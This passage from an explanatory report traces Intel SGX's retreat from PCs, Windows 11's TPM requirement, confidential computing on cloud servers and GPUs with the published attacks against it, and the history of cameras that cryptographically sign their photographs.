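Intel gave a short public explanation in *Rising to the Challenge*, where its vice-president Anil Rao wrote that the company had moved away from SGX on PCs to focus on "purpose-built security technologies" that suited its partners. He wrote that SGX was going "full steam ahead" on Intel's Xeon server chips. He gave little idea of what prompted the change and didn't mention attacks, costs or weak demand.

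Security flaws probably weren't the only reason Intel withdrew SGX from PCs. *What Hi-Fi?* blamed them, and the withdrawal did follow three years of damaging research, but Intel was expanding SGX on servers at the same time. The flaws should have worried Intel at least as much there, because cloud servers often run programs from many customers on the same processor, which *Unmitigated Risk* argues makes the flaws more practical to exploit than on a home PC.

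The cost of making the chips was probably not decisive in Intel's withdrawal of SGX from PCs. Costan and Devadas concluded that SGX needed very little new circuitry, apart from a unit to encrypt memory, because Intel had built most of SGX in microcode. Maintenance may have been a bigger burden. After each new attack, Intel had to write fixes for several generations of chips and get PC makers to distribute them, though few PC owners used the feature. The attacks could have contributed to the decision by adding to this work, but Intel has published no figures that would settle the question.

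The evidence for weak demand is stronger. Researchers struggled to find SGX software, and *Unmitigated Risk* argues that protecting films was too small a business to sustain the technology. Signal's use of SGX didn't depend on its customers' chips, and the examples Rao praised didn't either. In one of them, the insurer Swiss Re used SGX to work on pooled data without the participants revealing their records to each other.

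Intel also had a commercial reason to concentrate on servers. CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features* reported that Intel's rival AMD already offered confidential computing on mainstream server chips, while Intel had limited SGX to entry-level ones. Intel put SGX in its main server line in 2021, and Intel (2026) still lists it as a security feature.

Weak demand on PCs and competition for cloud customers explain better than the attacks do why Intel dropped SGX from PCs but kept it on servers. Intel could put SGX in millions of PCs, but it had no equivalent of Google's app store to make other companies use it. The film studios did have something PC owners wanted, but by 2021 most people watched films without a disc.

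## 2021–2026: Windows 11 and online games make the TPM compulsory

Microsoft could make PC owners use a TPM, whereas Intel had no way to make other companies use SGX. When Microsoft announced Windows 11 on 24 June 2021, the minimum requirements included TPM 2.0. TechSpot quoted the security commentator SwiftOnSecurity, who called this the biggest real change in Windows requirements since Vista and warned that "massive swathes" of PCs either had no TPM or had it disabled in firmware.

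Microsoft at first called TPM 2.0 a "soft floor" and the older TPM 1.2 a "hard floor", so a PC with the older version could still upgrade to Windows 11, though Microsoft advised against it. Within days the company deleted the distinction, as *Microsoft corrects its Windows 11 minimum PC requirements, and makes us sad* reports, and a PC that didn't meet the full requirements could not upgrade.

### How TPMs got into home PCs

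In 2016 many business computers had TPMs, but home PCs were less likely to have them, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices*. Microsoft changed this by requiring working TPMs in new models from that July, and enforced this through its hardware certification programme. Existing computers and those that people built themselves were exempt, as gHacks' *Find out if your computer supports TPM* noted.

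Manufacturers didn't have to add a chip, because they could emulate a TPM in another secure processor (Directions on Microsoft, 2016). By 2021 every processor that Windows 11 supported had an embedded TPM, according to Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021). PC makers therefore paid little extra, and people who bought a new home PC got a working TPM without having to know what it was.

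Since June 2013 Microsoft had also required manufacturers to ship PCs with Secure Boot enabled. Secure Boot prevents a PC from starting software that lacks an approved signature, whereas measured boot only records what the PC loaded. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 Upgrades Are Free* lists a PC capable of Secure Boot among the Windows 11 requirements, but an owner could leave Secure Boot off.

### PCs that worked but didn't qualify

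Many of the PCs that failed the test had a TPM. Windows 11 also required a recent processor, starting with Intel's 8th generation and AMD's Ryzen 2000 series. Kowatek's *Microsoft reiterates “non-negotiable” TPM 2.0 requirement for Windows 11* points out that this excluded a couple of generations of chips with TPM 2.0 built in. Microsoft's compatibility checker didn't explain clearly why a PC had failed, and the company withdrew it within days. Neowin reports that many people bought separate TPM chips after the announcement. Some probably only needed to change a firmware setting.

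Customers saw the new requirements as artificial and as an attempt to sell more PCs, according to Thurrott's *Non-Negotiable*. They had some grounds for this, because Windows 11 can run without a TPM. Microsoft let the first test version run on PCs without TPM 2.0 or an approved processor to see how a wider range of machines performed. In late 2024, heise online's *Microsoft sticks to system requirements for Windows 11* reported that the TPM rule still didn't apply to every version of Windows.

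The best argument for requiring a TPM anyway is that making it optional had already failed, as the NSA complained around 2011. If every Windows 11 PC has a TPM, Microsoft can turn on disk encryption by default, knowing the hardware will support it. Thurrott also considers whether the stricter requirements were "long overdue".

Some owners got round the TPM requirement because the Windows installer checked for a TPM on the PC itself and nobody had to verify the result remotely. Microsoft blocked one of these workarounds in August 2024, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft makes its stringent TPM 2.0 Windows 11 upgrade requirement "non-negotiable"*. That December, Hosking (2024), a Microsoft product manager, restated the requirement on a company blog. PCs that bypassed it would display a watermark calling the system unsupported, according to ITPro's *Microsoft refuses to back down on Windows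 11 hardware requirements*. Microsoft could have demanded a signed statement from a genuine TPM, which is much harder to fake, but it probably didn't need to because most people never tamper with an installer.

### Windows 10 loses its updates

Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. It offered businesses up to three more years of security updates, at a price that doubles each year. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026), a Dutch analysis for companies that manage other firms' computers, puts the second year at €130 per PC. A firm that kept 25 PCs on Windows 10 for all three years would pay 25 × (65 + 130 + 260) = €11,375, and would still have to replace them afterwards.

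Private users got better terms, with updates that WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) describes as free. Microsoft first offered them one extra year of updates, then on 25 June 2026 extended the offer to 12 October 2027. *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* (Bissett, 2026) reports that the company announced the extension in an editor's note on a blog post rather than in a press release.

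Windows 11 spread slowly at first. In November 2023, two years after its release, it ran on 26.66 per cent of Windows PCs, according to a StatCounter estimate based on web traffic and reported by Neowin. It passed 55 per cent in October 2025, the month Windows 10 lost support, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind*. WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026) reports that it had reached a record 74.2 per cent by October 2026, with Windows 10 at 25.22 per cent.

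These figures are rough. Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026) describes a rise of more than ten percentage points in one month, but by August the share was back below 69 per cent. People don't upgrade and switch back that quickly. Lansweeper, which helps organisations keep track of their computers, found Windows 10 on only 16.9 per cent of Windows PCs in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs*). The gap between this and the market-share figures could mean that businesses upgraded sooner than households.

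Windows 11 still reached a billion users faster than Windows 10 did, in 1,576 days compared with 1,706. TweakPC's *Windows 11 knackt die Milliarde und bleibt trotzdem eines der unbeliebtesten Windows* attributes much of this to the end of Windows 10 support. More people seem to have switched to avoid losing updates than for anything the TPM offered them.

### The discarded PCs

In 2024, Windows Central warned of potentially "the single biggest jump in junked and unsupported Windows 10 PCs". That phrase combines two outcomes, since an owner may throw a PC away or keep using it without updates. A year after support ended, about a quarter of Windows PCs were still running Windows 10, so many owners had kept theirs.

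That quarter includes PCs whose owners prefer Windows 10, so it doesn't measure how many PCs the rule excluded. In a June 2026 poll of Windows Central readers, 68 per cent said they would stay on Windows 10 through 2027 (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer*), though people who disliked Windows 11 had more reason to vote.

Sales figures are also inconclusive. WinFuture reports that PC sales in the third quarter of 2026 were more than 20 per cent lower than a year earlier. But some people had probably bought PCs in that earlier quarter to get ahead of the deadline, and a memory shortage had since raised prices. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* puts the average price increase for 2026 at just over 18 per cent.

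Nobody seems to have counted the PCs that owners discarded because of the requirements. A count would be difficult, since an owner who buys a new PC may sell the old one or install Linux on it. Many private users can also put off the decision until October 2027. Even a reliable count would overstate the TPM's part in the waste, because the processor rule excluded many PCs that had a TPM.

### Whether the requirement made PCs safer

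Microsoft's main figure in June 2021 was a 60 per cent reduction in malware on the devices it tested, which it attributed to a combination of features. These included disk encryption, Secure Boot, sign-in by fingerprint, face or PIN, and extra protection for the core of Windows. Several of these don't depend on a TPM, so the figure doesn't measure how much the TPM contributed.

Microsoft gave a fuller defence two months later in its *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements and the PC Health Check* (2021). Microsoft reported that organisations that had replaced older login methods with multi-factor or passwordless ones suffered 67 per cent fewer compromises. But organisations can make this change without TPMs, for instance by sending codes to phones, and those that make it are probably more careful in other ways too.

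Microsoft also found that serious crashes were 52 per cent more common on test PCs that did not meet the requirements, and it described the PCs that did as 99.8 per cent crash-free. If both figures use the same measure, the other PCs were still about 99.7 per cent crash-free, since 0.2 × 1.52 is roughly 0.3. The difference is a weak reason to replace a computer, and it has more to do with old drivers than with the TPM.

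Practical 365's *Windows 11 TPM Requirement in Context* argues that a TPM does little against the most common attacks. It doesn't stop ransomware from encrypting files or protect someone who types a password into a fake website. According to the article, it should give better protection against disk theft, the theft of stored credentials and malware that loads before Windows. Microsoft cited a 2020 survey by the research firm Forrester in which lost or stolen devices played a part in 20 per cent of breaches.

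A more recent comparison, *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10*, reports that the average business PC with Windows 10 has 1,903 known, unfixed vulnerabilities, against 652 with Windows 11. Much of that difference probably comes from which PCs still get updates, rather than from their TPMs. The hardware requirements may even have increased the number of vulnerable machines by keeping some PCs on Windows 10.

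### Online games start checking

In August 2025 the games publisher EA announced that anyone playing Battlefield 6 on a PC would have to turn on Secure Boot (*Secure Boot Information*, 2025). The game came out on 10 October, four days before Windows 10 lost support. Battlefield 6 and Activision's Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 also required TPM 2.0, according to TheSixthAxis' *Battlefield 6 and Black Ops 7 both need Secure Boot*.

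Some game makers had started earlier with narrower rules. In a comment on the Linux news site LWN, excors (2025) recalled that the shooter Valorant had required Secure Boot for at least four years, probably from everyone on Windows 11 but only from Windows 10 players whose activity looked suspicious. Fortnite began requiring it for high-level tournament matches in February 2025. These companies could be strict without losing everyone who had an older device, like the streaming services that gave less secure phones lower-quality video.

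A cheating program that loads before Windows can hide from a game's anti-cheat software. Secure Boot makes that harder by blocking unapproved software at start-up. EA said it also used the TPM against other kinds of cheating. The TPM's unique key could, for example, help a game maker recognise a computer it had banned, even if the player opened a new account.

The protection this requirement gives depends on how the game checks it. A cheat with enough control over Windows can fake the settings Windows reports, but not a start-up record signed by the TPM. Either way, a player whose PC fails the check can't get into the game.

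Slashdot's *Battlefield 6 Dev Apologizes For Requiring Secure Boot To Power Anti-Cheat Tools* quotes a report that some players couldn't get Secure Boot to work, while others didn't want EA's software to run in the kernel, the most powerful part of Windows. TechSpot's *Battlefield 6 anti-cheat system requires Secure Boot* explains that the software also made the game unplayable on Linux and on the Steam Deck, a handheld console that runs Linux. Of these problems, only the trouble with Secure Boot came from the hardware requirement; the others came from EA's software. The same kind of trouble with settings had kept companies from turning on their TPMs.

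Battlefield 6's technical director, Christian Buhl, conceded that the friction caused by requiring Secure Boot "sucks" but called it "a trade-off that was worth it", PC Gamer reported. EA counted more than 330,000 blocked attempts to cheat or tamper during the public test (Kicevski, 2025, *Battlefield 6 Secure Boot Requirement Blocks Players After Beta, DICE/EA Respond*). The count excludes undetected cheats and doesn't show how many attempts EA would have caught without Secure Boot.

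These checks restrict the PC's owner, since Schoen's Owner Override would defeat them. But honest players suffer when others cheat, and many will accept a check on their own PC if everyone else has to pass it too. Film studios could never offer viewers a similar benefit in return for DRM. The timing also helped game makers, because by 2025 PC makers had been shipping new models with working TPMs for nine years.

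### Who else checks

Outside games, making TPMs compulsory has mostly increased their local use. Microsoft's August 2021 post defending the requirement concentrated on sign-in and disk encryption. When someone signs in with a fingerprint or PIN, the TPM protects a secret that replaces a password. Neither this nor BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, requires a remote party to know what software the PC has loaded. The post mentions only in passing that a PC can send its start-up hashes "to the cloud to verify integrity".

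Employers can use those hashes to decide which laptops to admit to their networks, but nobody seems to have published how many do. If banks and shops demanded attestations, they would still turn away customers with older PCs.

Some companies have not yet enabled the TPM on all their PCs. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) began adding a recommendation to its business security software that identifies eligible PCs whose TPM 2.0 is not enabled. An employer with such PCs can't yet be refusing network access to every laptop that fails attestation.

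## 2017–2026: Cloud providers adopt confidential computing

SGX survived on servers because cloud customers, unlike PC owners, run their software on computers that someone else controls. A hospital that rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google usually gets a virtual machine (VM), which behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with other customers' VMs. A program called the hypervisor divides up the server and can normally read or change anything in any VM's memory. A hacker or an employee who takes control of the hypervisor can do the same.

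Cloud companies have long responded to this worry with background checks and access audits. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), who work for a confidential-computing company, point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that these controls do not reduce the hypervisor's power. Confidential computing removes much of that power by running customers' workloads inside enclaves.

Like Signal, cloud companies willingly accept this restriction on their own machines. They do so because it lets them sell to customers who would otherwise keep sensitive data on their own premises. They can put the right processors in a few data centres, offer them to customers who want them, and still serve everyone else.

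### Protecting a whole virtual machine

AMD chose to protect the whole VM, so customers could run their existing programs, whereas SGX made developers split theirs. Its first version, SEV, came with server processors in 2017 and encrypted the VM's memory. SEV-SNP, which also protects against tampering, followed in 2021, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*. Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Unmitigated Risk puts the slowdown for most programs at less than 10 per cent.

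Asad and colleagues explain how SEV-SNP works:

1. A small separate processor on the chip generates a random key for each VM. The hypervisor never receives it.
2. The chip encrypts the VM's data on its way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back. It also encrypts the VM's working state whenever the hypervisor takes over.
3. The hypervisor still decides where in memory each page of the VM's data goes. Without being able to read a page, it could put back an old copy, so that a bank's program saw yesterday's balance. The processor therefore keeps a table of which page belongs where and checks it during memory accesses.
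4. The separate processor hashes the VM's initial contents and signs the result, using a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip.

The hypervisor can still switch the VM off. Customers protect themselves against that with contracts and backup providers.

Protected VMs are convenient, but each one contains an entire operating system. A flaw anywhere in it could let an attacker in, and the customer has more software to keep track of than with SGX.

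### Nvidia's AI processors

AI models run mainly on graphics processors, or GPUs, but none of these technologies protected data after it moved from the main processor to a GPU. Nvidia previewed confidential computing on its H100 GPU in 2023 and made it generally available in April 2024. McDowell (2024), in *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing*, calls the H100 the first GPU with the feature. Until then, Unmitigated Risk argues, confidential computing had served niches such as financial and medical data. AI companies brought a much larger market because their models are very expensive to train and therefore worth stealing.

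The GPU works alongside a VM protected by SEV-SNP or TDX. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together the design in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*:

1. The VM and the GPU agree on secret keys.
2. The VM encrypts its data and leaves it in a shared area of memory, where the hypervisor can see only ciphertext.
3. The GPU collects the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Nvidia doesn't encrypt that memory, which sits in the same sealed package as the processor, because it considers opening the package to probe it impractical. Hardware barriers keep other software out.
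4. The GPU signs a report of its identity, firmware and security settings, which the VM checks.

According to Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), programs can run on the GPU only after it passes this check. The programs need no changes. Nvidia later extended the protection to servers with eight H100s or H200s working for one VM, though data passing directly between those GPUs isn't encrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this data. Nvidia's release notes also list the H20 and H800, which it designed for the Chinese market.

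Outsiders can't verify much of this. Gu and colleagues could study the source code of only one component, and they found that Nvidia's patents and a presentation were inconsistent about which part of the GPU signs the report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) concludes that the design is a major step forward but doesn't always protect the information surrounding the encrypted data, such as the queues that organise messages.

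### What a customer has to check

AMD tells customers to start a VM without secrets in it and to send them only after the VM attests. The customer or its software checks the attestation report's signature, certificates, freshness and measurement. It should also confirm that the chip's firmware has the fixes for known flaws, that debugging is off, and that the optional protections it wants are on. If the work uses a GPU, the GPU's report must also pass, and the customer needs to confirm that the GPU is attached to its own VM.

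A customer can delegate the verification, as companies do when Microsoft's service checks their laptops. But a customer who lets the cloud company verify its own servers must again trust that company, as Unmitigated Risk points out. Intel sells a separate verification service for this reason.

*Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports on a July 2025 survey of 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC. Of their organisations, 75 per cent were using confidential computing, but most of those were only testing it, and just 18 per cent had it in production. The share in production among organisations in general is probably lower, because an industry group sponsored the survey and every respondent worked with systems for confidential or regulated data.

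Validating attestations was the difficulty respondents named most often, at 84.5 per cent. Only 21.3 per cent named slower performance. Nobody seems to have published how many customers verify attestations themselves. Given how many find it hard, some are probably paying for protected VMs without ever checking that the VMs are protected.

### Services that do the checking for their users

Apple removed that burden from iPhone owners with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the phone. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every version of the server software in a public log. The phone communicates only with servers whose measurements match an entry in the log, and outside researchers can run the software to test Apple's claims.

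This is attestation at the enforced stage, with millions of relying parties who don't know they rely on it. Apple could do this because it writes the software on both the phone and the server, and compiles the list of correct measurements, which nobody had done for TPMs. But Apple also makes the phone that does the checking, so it could cheat there. The log mainly makes it hard to introduce a malicious version of the server software without leaving public evidence.

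Meta uses SEV-SNP to add AI features to WhatsApp because it had promised users that it couldn't read their messages, and sending those messages to an ordinary AI server would have broken that promise. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, using its own AI chips. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, has built an AI chat service called Confer on the same principle.

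Companies that own AI models can be relying parties too. A design Nvidia published in March 2026 keeps a model encrypted until the server that will run it has attested. This lets the owner rent out the model on other companies' machines without giving them a readable copy.

### Three cheap attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that need physical access to a server. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the memory and the rest of the machine.

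| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD: outside what they promise |
| WireTap | Up to about $1,000 | SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 | Intel: outside what it promises |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory; Nvidia's GPU protection indirectly | Intel and AMD: outside what they promise. Nvidia: physical security reduces the risk |

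The prices come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), The Hacker News (2025) and KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues at Birmingham. The prices matter because a laboratory set-up for this kind of work had been thought to cost far more, which made the risk easier to dismiss.

The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. The original SGX on PCs also used a number that changed with every write, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that this version resisted such attacks.

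The PC version of Intel's SGX protected only a small region of memory, which made stronger encryption practical. Servers may need to encrypt terabytes, and Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the stronger method would slow them seriously. So when Intel moved SGX to large servers, it gave up a defence against anyone with physical access to the machine.

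TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel still classed as trusted. With these keys, an attacker could forge attestations, as Foreshadow had allowed on older chips. Because an Nvidia GPU's attestation report wasn't tied to a particular VM, an attacker could also present a valid report from someone else's GPU and run a supposedly private AI chat without protection. Two months earlier, Nvidia's white paper had listed among its goals that interposers on memory connections "cannot leak data or code".

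Intel (2025) said it wouldn't list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, though it recommended a memory-integrity setting on newer Xeons that helps against Battering RAM. Its position didn't change after TEE.fail. AMD also announced no fix. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD's response to a report from the KU Leuven team and others, refers readers to the published limits of SEV-SNP.

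Blockchain projects were most at risk because they let strangers run the servers. Secret Network, whose master key researchers had already obtained once, stopped admitting new machines and limited itself to a list of known operators. BuilderNet, which assembles millions of dollars' worth of Ethereum transactions a month, had announced no countermeasures when Goodin wrote. The large cloud companies kept selling confidential computing, and Unmitigated Risk judges that the attacks aren't stopping adoption.

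### Attacks in 2026 that need no physical access

Some later attacks fall outside the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks. In 2026 researchers from San Diego, Google and the German institute CISPA presented TDXRay, in which they reconstructed, word for word, what users had typed to an AI model inside a TDX-protected VM. They did this without breaking the encryption, by watching which parts of memory the model's software accessed as it split the text into tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

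This requires control of the host's software, which is the threat TDX is supposed to guard against. AMD's *TDXRay* states that such leaks are known and fall outside SEV-SNP's guarantees as well. It recommends that developers write programs whose behaviour doesn't depend on the secrets they handle. That advice is reasonable, but customers had chosen protected VMs largely to avoid rewriting their programs.

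In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported a more fundamental break, a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Asad and colleagues say that such an attack lets an attacker forge attestations for those chips. An update can't replace the secret because it is fused into the hardware. Customers can refuse to use Milan servers, but only if they check which chip they have been given, and many rarely think about that.

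### Why the promise excludes whoever holds the machine

SEV-SNP's security model treats the company that houses the server as trusted and the company that runs the hypervisor as untrusted. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that these are usually the same company. HD Moore, a veteran security researcher, told Goodin he was surprised to see physical access excluded "when it's the entire point". Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) makes the same objection.

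Buyers could easily have missed the exclusion of physical attacks. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers" and that Meta made a similar claim. Meta told him that WhatsApp had extra safeguards to stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but didn't dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD chips.

Excluding physical attacks is still a sensible tradeoff for most cloud customers. Someone who steals an administrator's password can attack thousands of servers remotely, while someone using TEE.fail has to enter a guarded building, open the right server and also control its operating system. A large cloud company can assign physical access and system administration to different people and record who enters the building. It would also lose a lot of business if customers learned that it had tapped their memory. Blocking the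 attack in hardware would make every server more expensive. Intel cites that cost as its reason for not doing so, and few customers would want to pay it.

In December 2025, AMD issued cheap fixes for a different physical attack, even though *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that attack was also outside what AMD promises to protect against. The limit on those promises therefore reflects what protection costs as well as what is possible.

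This arrangement has gaps even in the cloud. A government could order a provider to tap its own servers. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that users can't verify whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". Intel suggests that a server's owner could identify itself during attestation, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their machines. With either method, a hospital could confirm that its VM was in a Microsoft building, which is most of what it needs to know.

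A regulator checking the machine's owner would gain much less from that information. The owner already has the server and doesn't need to smuggle equipment past a guard. It also has a reason to cheat, whereas a cloud company normally profits by keeping its customers' data safe. Using these features to verify what AI chips are doing would mean relying on them against the one attacker the vendors exclude. Secret Network could respond by admitting only operators it trusted, but a regulator can't limit its checks to trusted owners.

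## 2002–2026: Cameras that sign their photographs

Camera makers can't exclude physical attacks from their promises, as vendors of confidential computing can, because anyone who wants to pass off a fake photograph as genuine can buy the camera and open it. Canon, Nikon and others have been trying since 2002 to make cameras whose signatures people can believe despite this. By December 2026 many cameras and phones could sign photographs, but there was little evidence that anyone outside a few newsrooms checked the signatures.

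### Canon and Nikon sell verification kits

In September 2002 Canon announced the EOS-1Ds, an $8,999 camera mainly for studio photographers. Buyers could add a verification kit with a smart card, a card reader and Windows software. In its press release, reproduced in *Canon announces 11 megapixel EOS digicam* (Tomkins, 2002), Canon called the camera "the world's first digital SLR that can prove its images are unaltered" and suggested that police forces might want it. Nikon (2006) announced a similar feature for its D2Xs, also with separate checking software. By 2011 Nikon's system cost $489, according to Nikon Rumors.

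An insurer or newspaper that received a signed photograph therefore had to buy the right manufacturer's product to check it. Some organisations did, and ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) reports that the Associated Press relied on Canon's system to enforce its rules against manipulating photos. Japan's information technology agency IPA (2007) also lists an official security certificate for the version of Canon's system in the EOS-1D Mark III.

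ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that sells password-recovery and forensic tools, announced on 30 November 2010 that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras. It published doctored photographs that Canon's own verification kit accepted as originals. Five months later, ElcomSoft (2011) reported doing the same with Nikon's system and listed nine affected models. The company was using the work to advertise its skills, but anyone with the verification kits could test the fakes.

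According to Computerworld, ElcomSoft analyst Dmitry Sklyarov said Canon's flaw couldn't be fixed. Canon didn't offer a fix. Canon's *Information Regarding Original Data Security and Original Data Verification Kits* warns that the kits may accept retouched pictures as authentic, and tells worried customers to contact support. Nikon gave ElcomSoft no meaningful response.

These breaks did more damage than the theft of DVD keys. DVD players still played films after DeCSS, but a signature on a photograph is useful only if people believe it. A stolen signing key also casts doubt on old pictures, since a forger can put an old date on a new fake. ElcomSoft's chief executive asked how anyone could know that others hadn't been forging photographs for years. Nobody seems to have published how many kits Canon and Nikon sold, so it's hard to tell whether they had much business to lose.

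### How content credentials work

The next attempt was a shared standard. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, and Microsoft and the BBC started Project Origin the same year. In 2021 they combined their work in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Content credentials are signed records, in C2PA's format, of how someone made an image or recording. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, describe the parts of such a record. For a press photograph, the process goes roughly like this:

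1. The camera computes a hash of the image.
2. It writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model, the settings and the time.
3. It signs the hash and the assertions with its secret key. The signed package is called a manifest. Better designs keep the key in protected hardware, as phones do.
4. A separate timestamp service can sign a statement that the manifest existed at a certain time.
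5. When a picture editor crops the photograph, the camera's hash no longer fits. The editing program writes a second manifest, which records the crop, refers back to the camera's manifest and contains a hash of the new version. The program signs this with its own key.
6. A reader's software hashes the picture it received, checks the signatures, and looks for the signers' certificates on a trust list.

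In simplified form, the camera's signature is σ₁ = Sign(*s₁*, H(*P*) ‖ H(*A*)), where *P* is the original photograph, *A* is the camera's assertions and H is the hash function. The editing program's signature is σ₂ = Sign(*s₂*, H(*P′*) ‖ H(*A′*) ‖ H(*M₁*)), where *P′* is the cropped picture, *A′* is the record of the crop and *M₁* is the camera's manifest. Altering the camera's manifest later changes H(*M₁*), which makes σ₂ invalid.

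But the reader usually has only *P′*. She can't recompute H(*P*), so she has to trust that the editing program started from the real *P* and recorded every edit.

The trust list names the certificate issuers that C2PA has accepted. Without it, a valid signature would show very little, because anyone can make a certificate and sign a fake with it. C2PA introduced its official list in 2025, along with a programme that tests whether products follow the standard.

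A camera can't sign a relying party's nonce, as a laptop does, because no relying party is involved yet when the photograph is taken. It has to date the photograph using its own clock or a timestamp service. Canon (2026) warns that the time in its credentials comes from the camera's internal clock and may not match the real time. A timestamp service is more reliable, but it shows only that the signed picture existed by a certain time, not how long before then the camera took it.

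### From Leica to the Pixel 10

Leica's M11-P, released in 2023, was the first camera with content credentials. *These are the best C2PA cameras that add Content Credentials* (Oakley, 2026) notes that Leica uses a dedicated chip to sign pictures as the camera takes them, but lists "Content Credentials workarounds seem easy" among the camera's drawbacks.

Sony also began trials with news organisations in 2023, and later provided signing for everyday reporting and international sports events. On 2 December 2026 it opened the system to individual photographers, as Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, released in early 2025, attached credentials to pictures edited with AI but not to ordinary photographs. Google's Pixel 10, which followed later that year, signed every photograph. *C2PA Investigations*, a set of slides by the software developer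 Tim Bray, describes this feature as "Not optional!"

| Maker | Available from | What gets a signature | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | 2023 | Photographs from several models | Built into the camera |
| Sony | 2023 for news organisations, December 2026 for individuals | Photographs from ten models, and video for news organisations only | $24.99 a year for individuals; shareable reports cost extra after the first each month |
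| Google | 2025 | Every Pixel 10 photograph | On by default, with no way to turn it off |
| Nikon | August 2025 | Photographs from registered Z6 III cameras | Suspended since September 2025 |
| Canon | May 2026 | Photographs from the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | Paid service for news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Apple | September 2026 | iPhone 18 Pro photographs taken in a special mode, in Apple's own format | The owner has to opt in |

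Even specialists disagree about which camera makers belong on such a list. Oakley recommends two Fujifilm cameras for their free content credentials, but Stout wrote in December 2026 that Fujifilm had yet to release anything.

A Sony owner who wants up to 30 report credits a month pays $24.99 + 12 × $7.99 = $120.87 a year before tax. That isn't much for a professional with a camera worth thousands, but most photographers have no client who asks for the reports. Pixel owners don't need to buy or enable anything, so Google's approach avoids the problem that had kept TPMs switched off. In the terms used earlier, signing on the Pixel is shipped and enabled, but whether anyone relies on it depends on the people who see the pictures.

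### Nikon signs a picture of a pug flying a plane

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III in a software update on 27 August 2025. It described the service as "primarily aimed at media organizations and creators" who needed a high level of trust. The service was in beta, but anyone with the camera could sign up.

Within about a week, Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two Z6 IIIs, found that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* traces the fault to the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one. The camera accepted an unsigned picture from another camera as one of the shots, then signed the combined image. Horshack's test picture read "Hacked by Horshack!" and passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker, although the signing camera had contributed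 only a black frame.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug in a pilot's uniform at the controls of a jet. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of a screen.

Horshack got the camera's software to put a valid signature on an image it shouldn't have signed and, unlike ElcomSoft, did so without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. Protecting a key in hardware doesn't help if an overlooked feature lets someone get any picture signed with it.

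Later in September Nikon emailed everyone who had registered. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the message, which said Nikon would invalidate all the certificates it had issued since the launch. The credentials on customers' pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon had little choice, since forged and genuine pictures carried the same kind of signature. But photographers who had used the service properly also lost their proof. Unlike the owner of a revoked disc player, they couldn't fix the problem with an update, because they couldn't photograph the same moment again.

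### The checkers that didn't check

Revoking the certificates didn't stop the fakes from passing. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, Nikon could remove a certificate from a camera only when the owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, so someone who stayed offline could keep signing.

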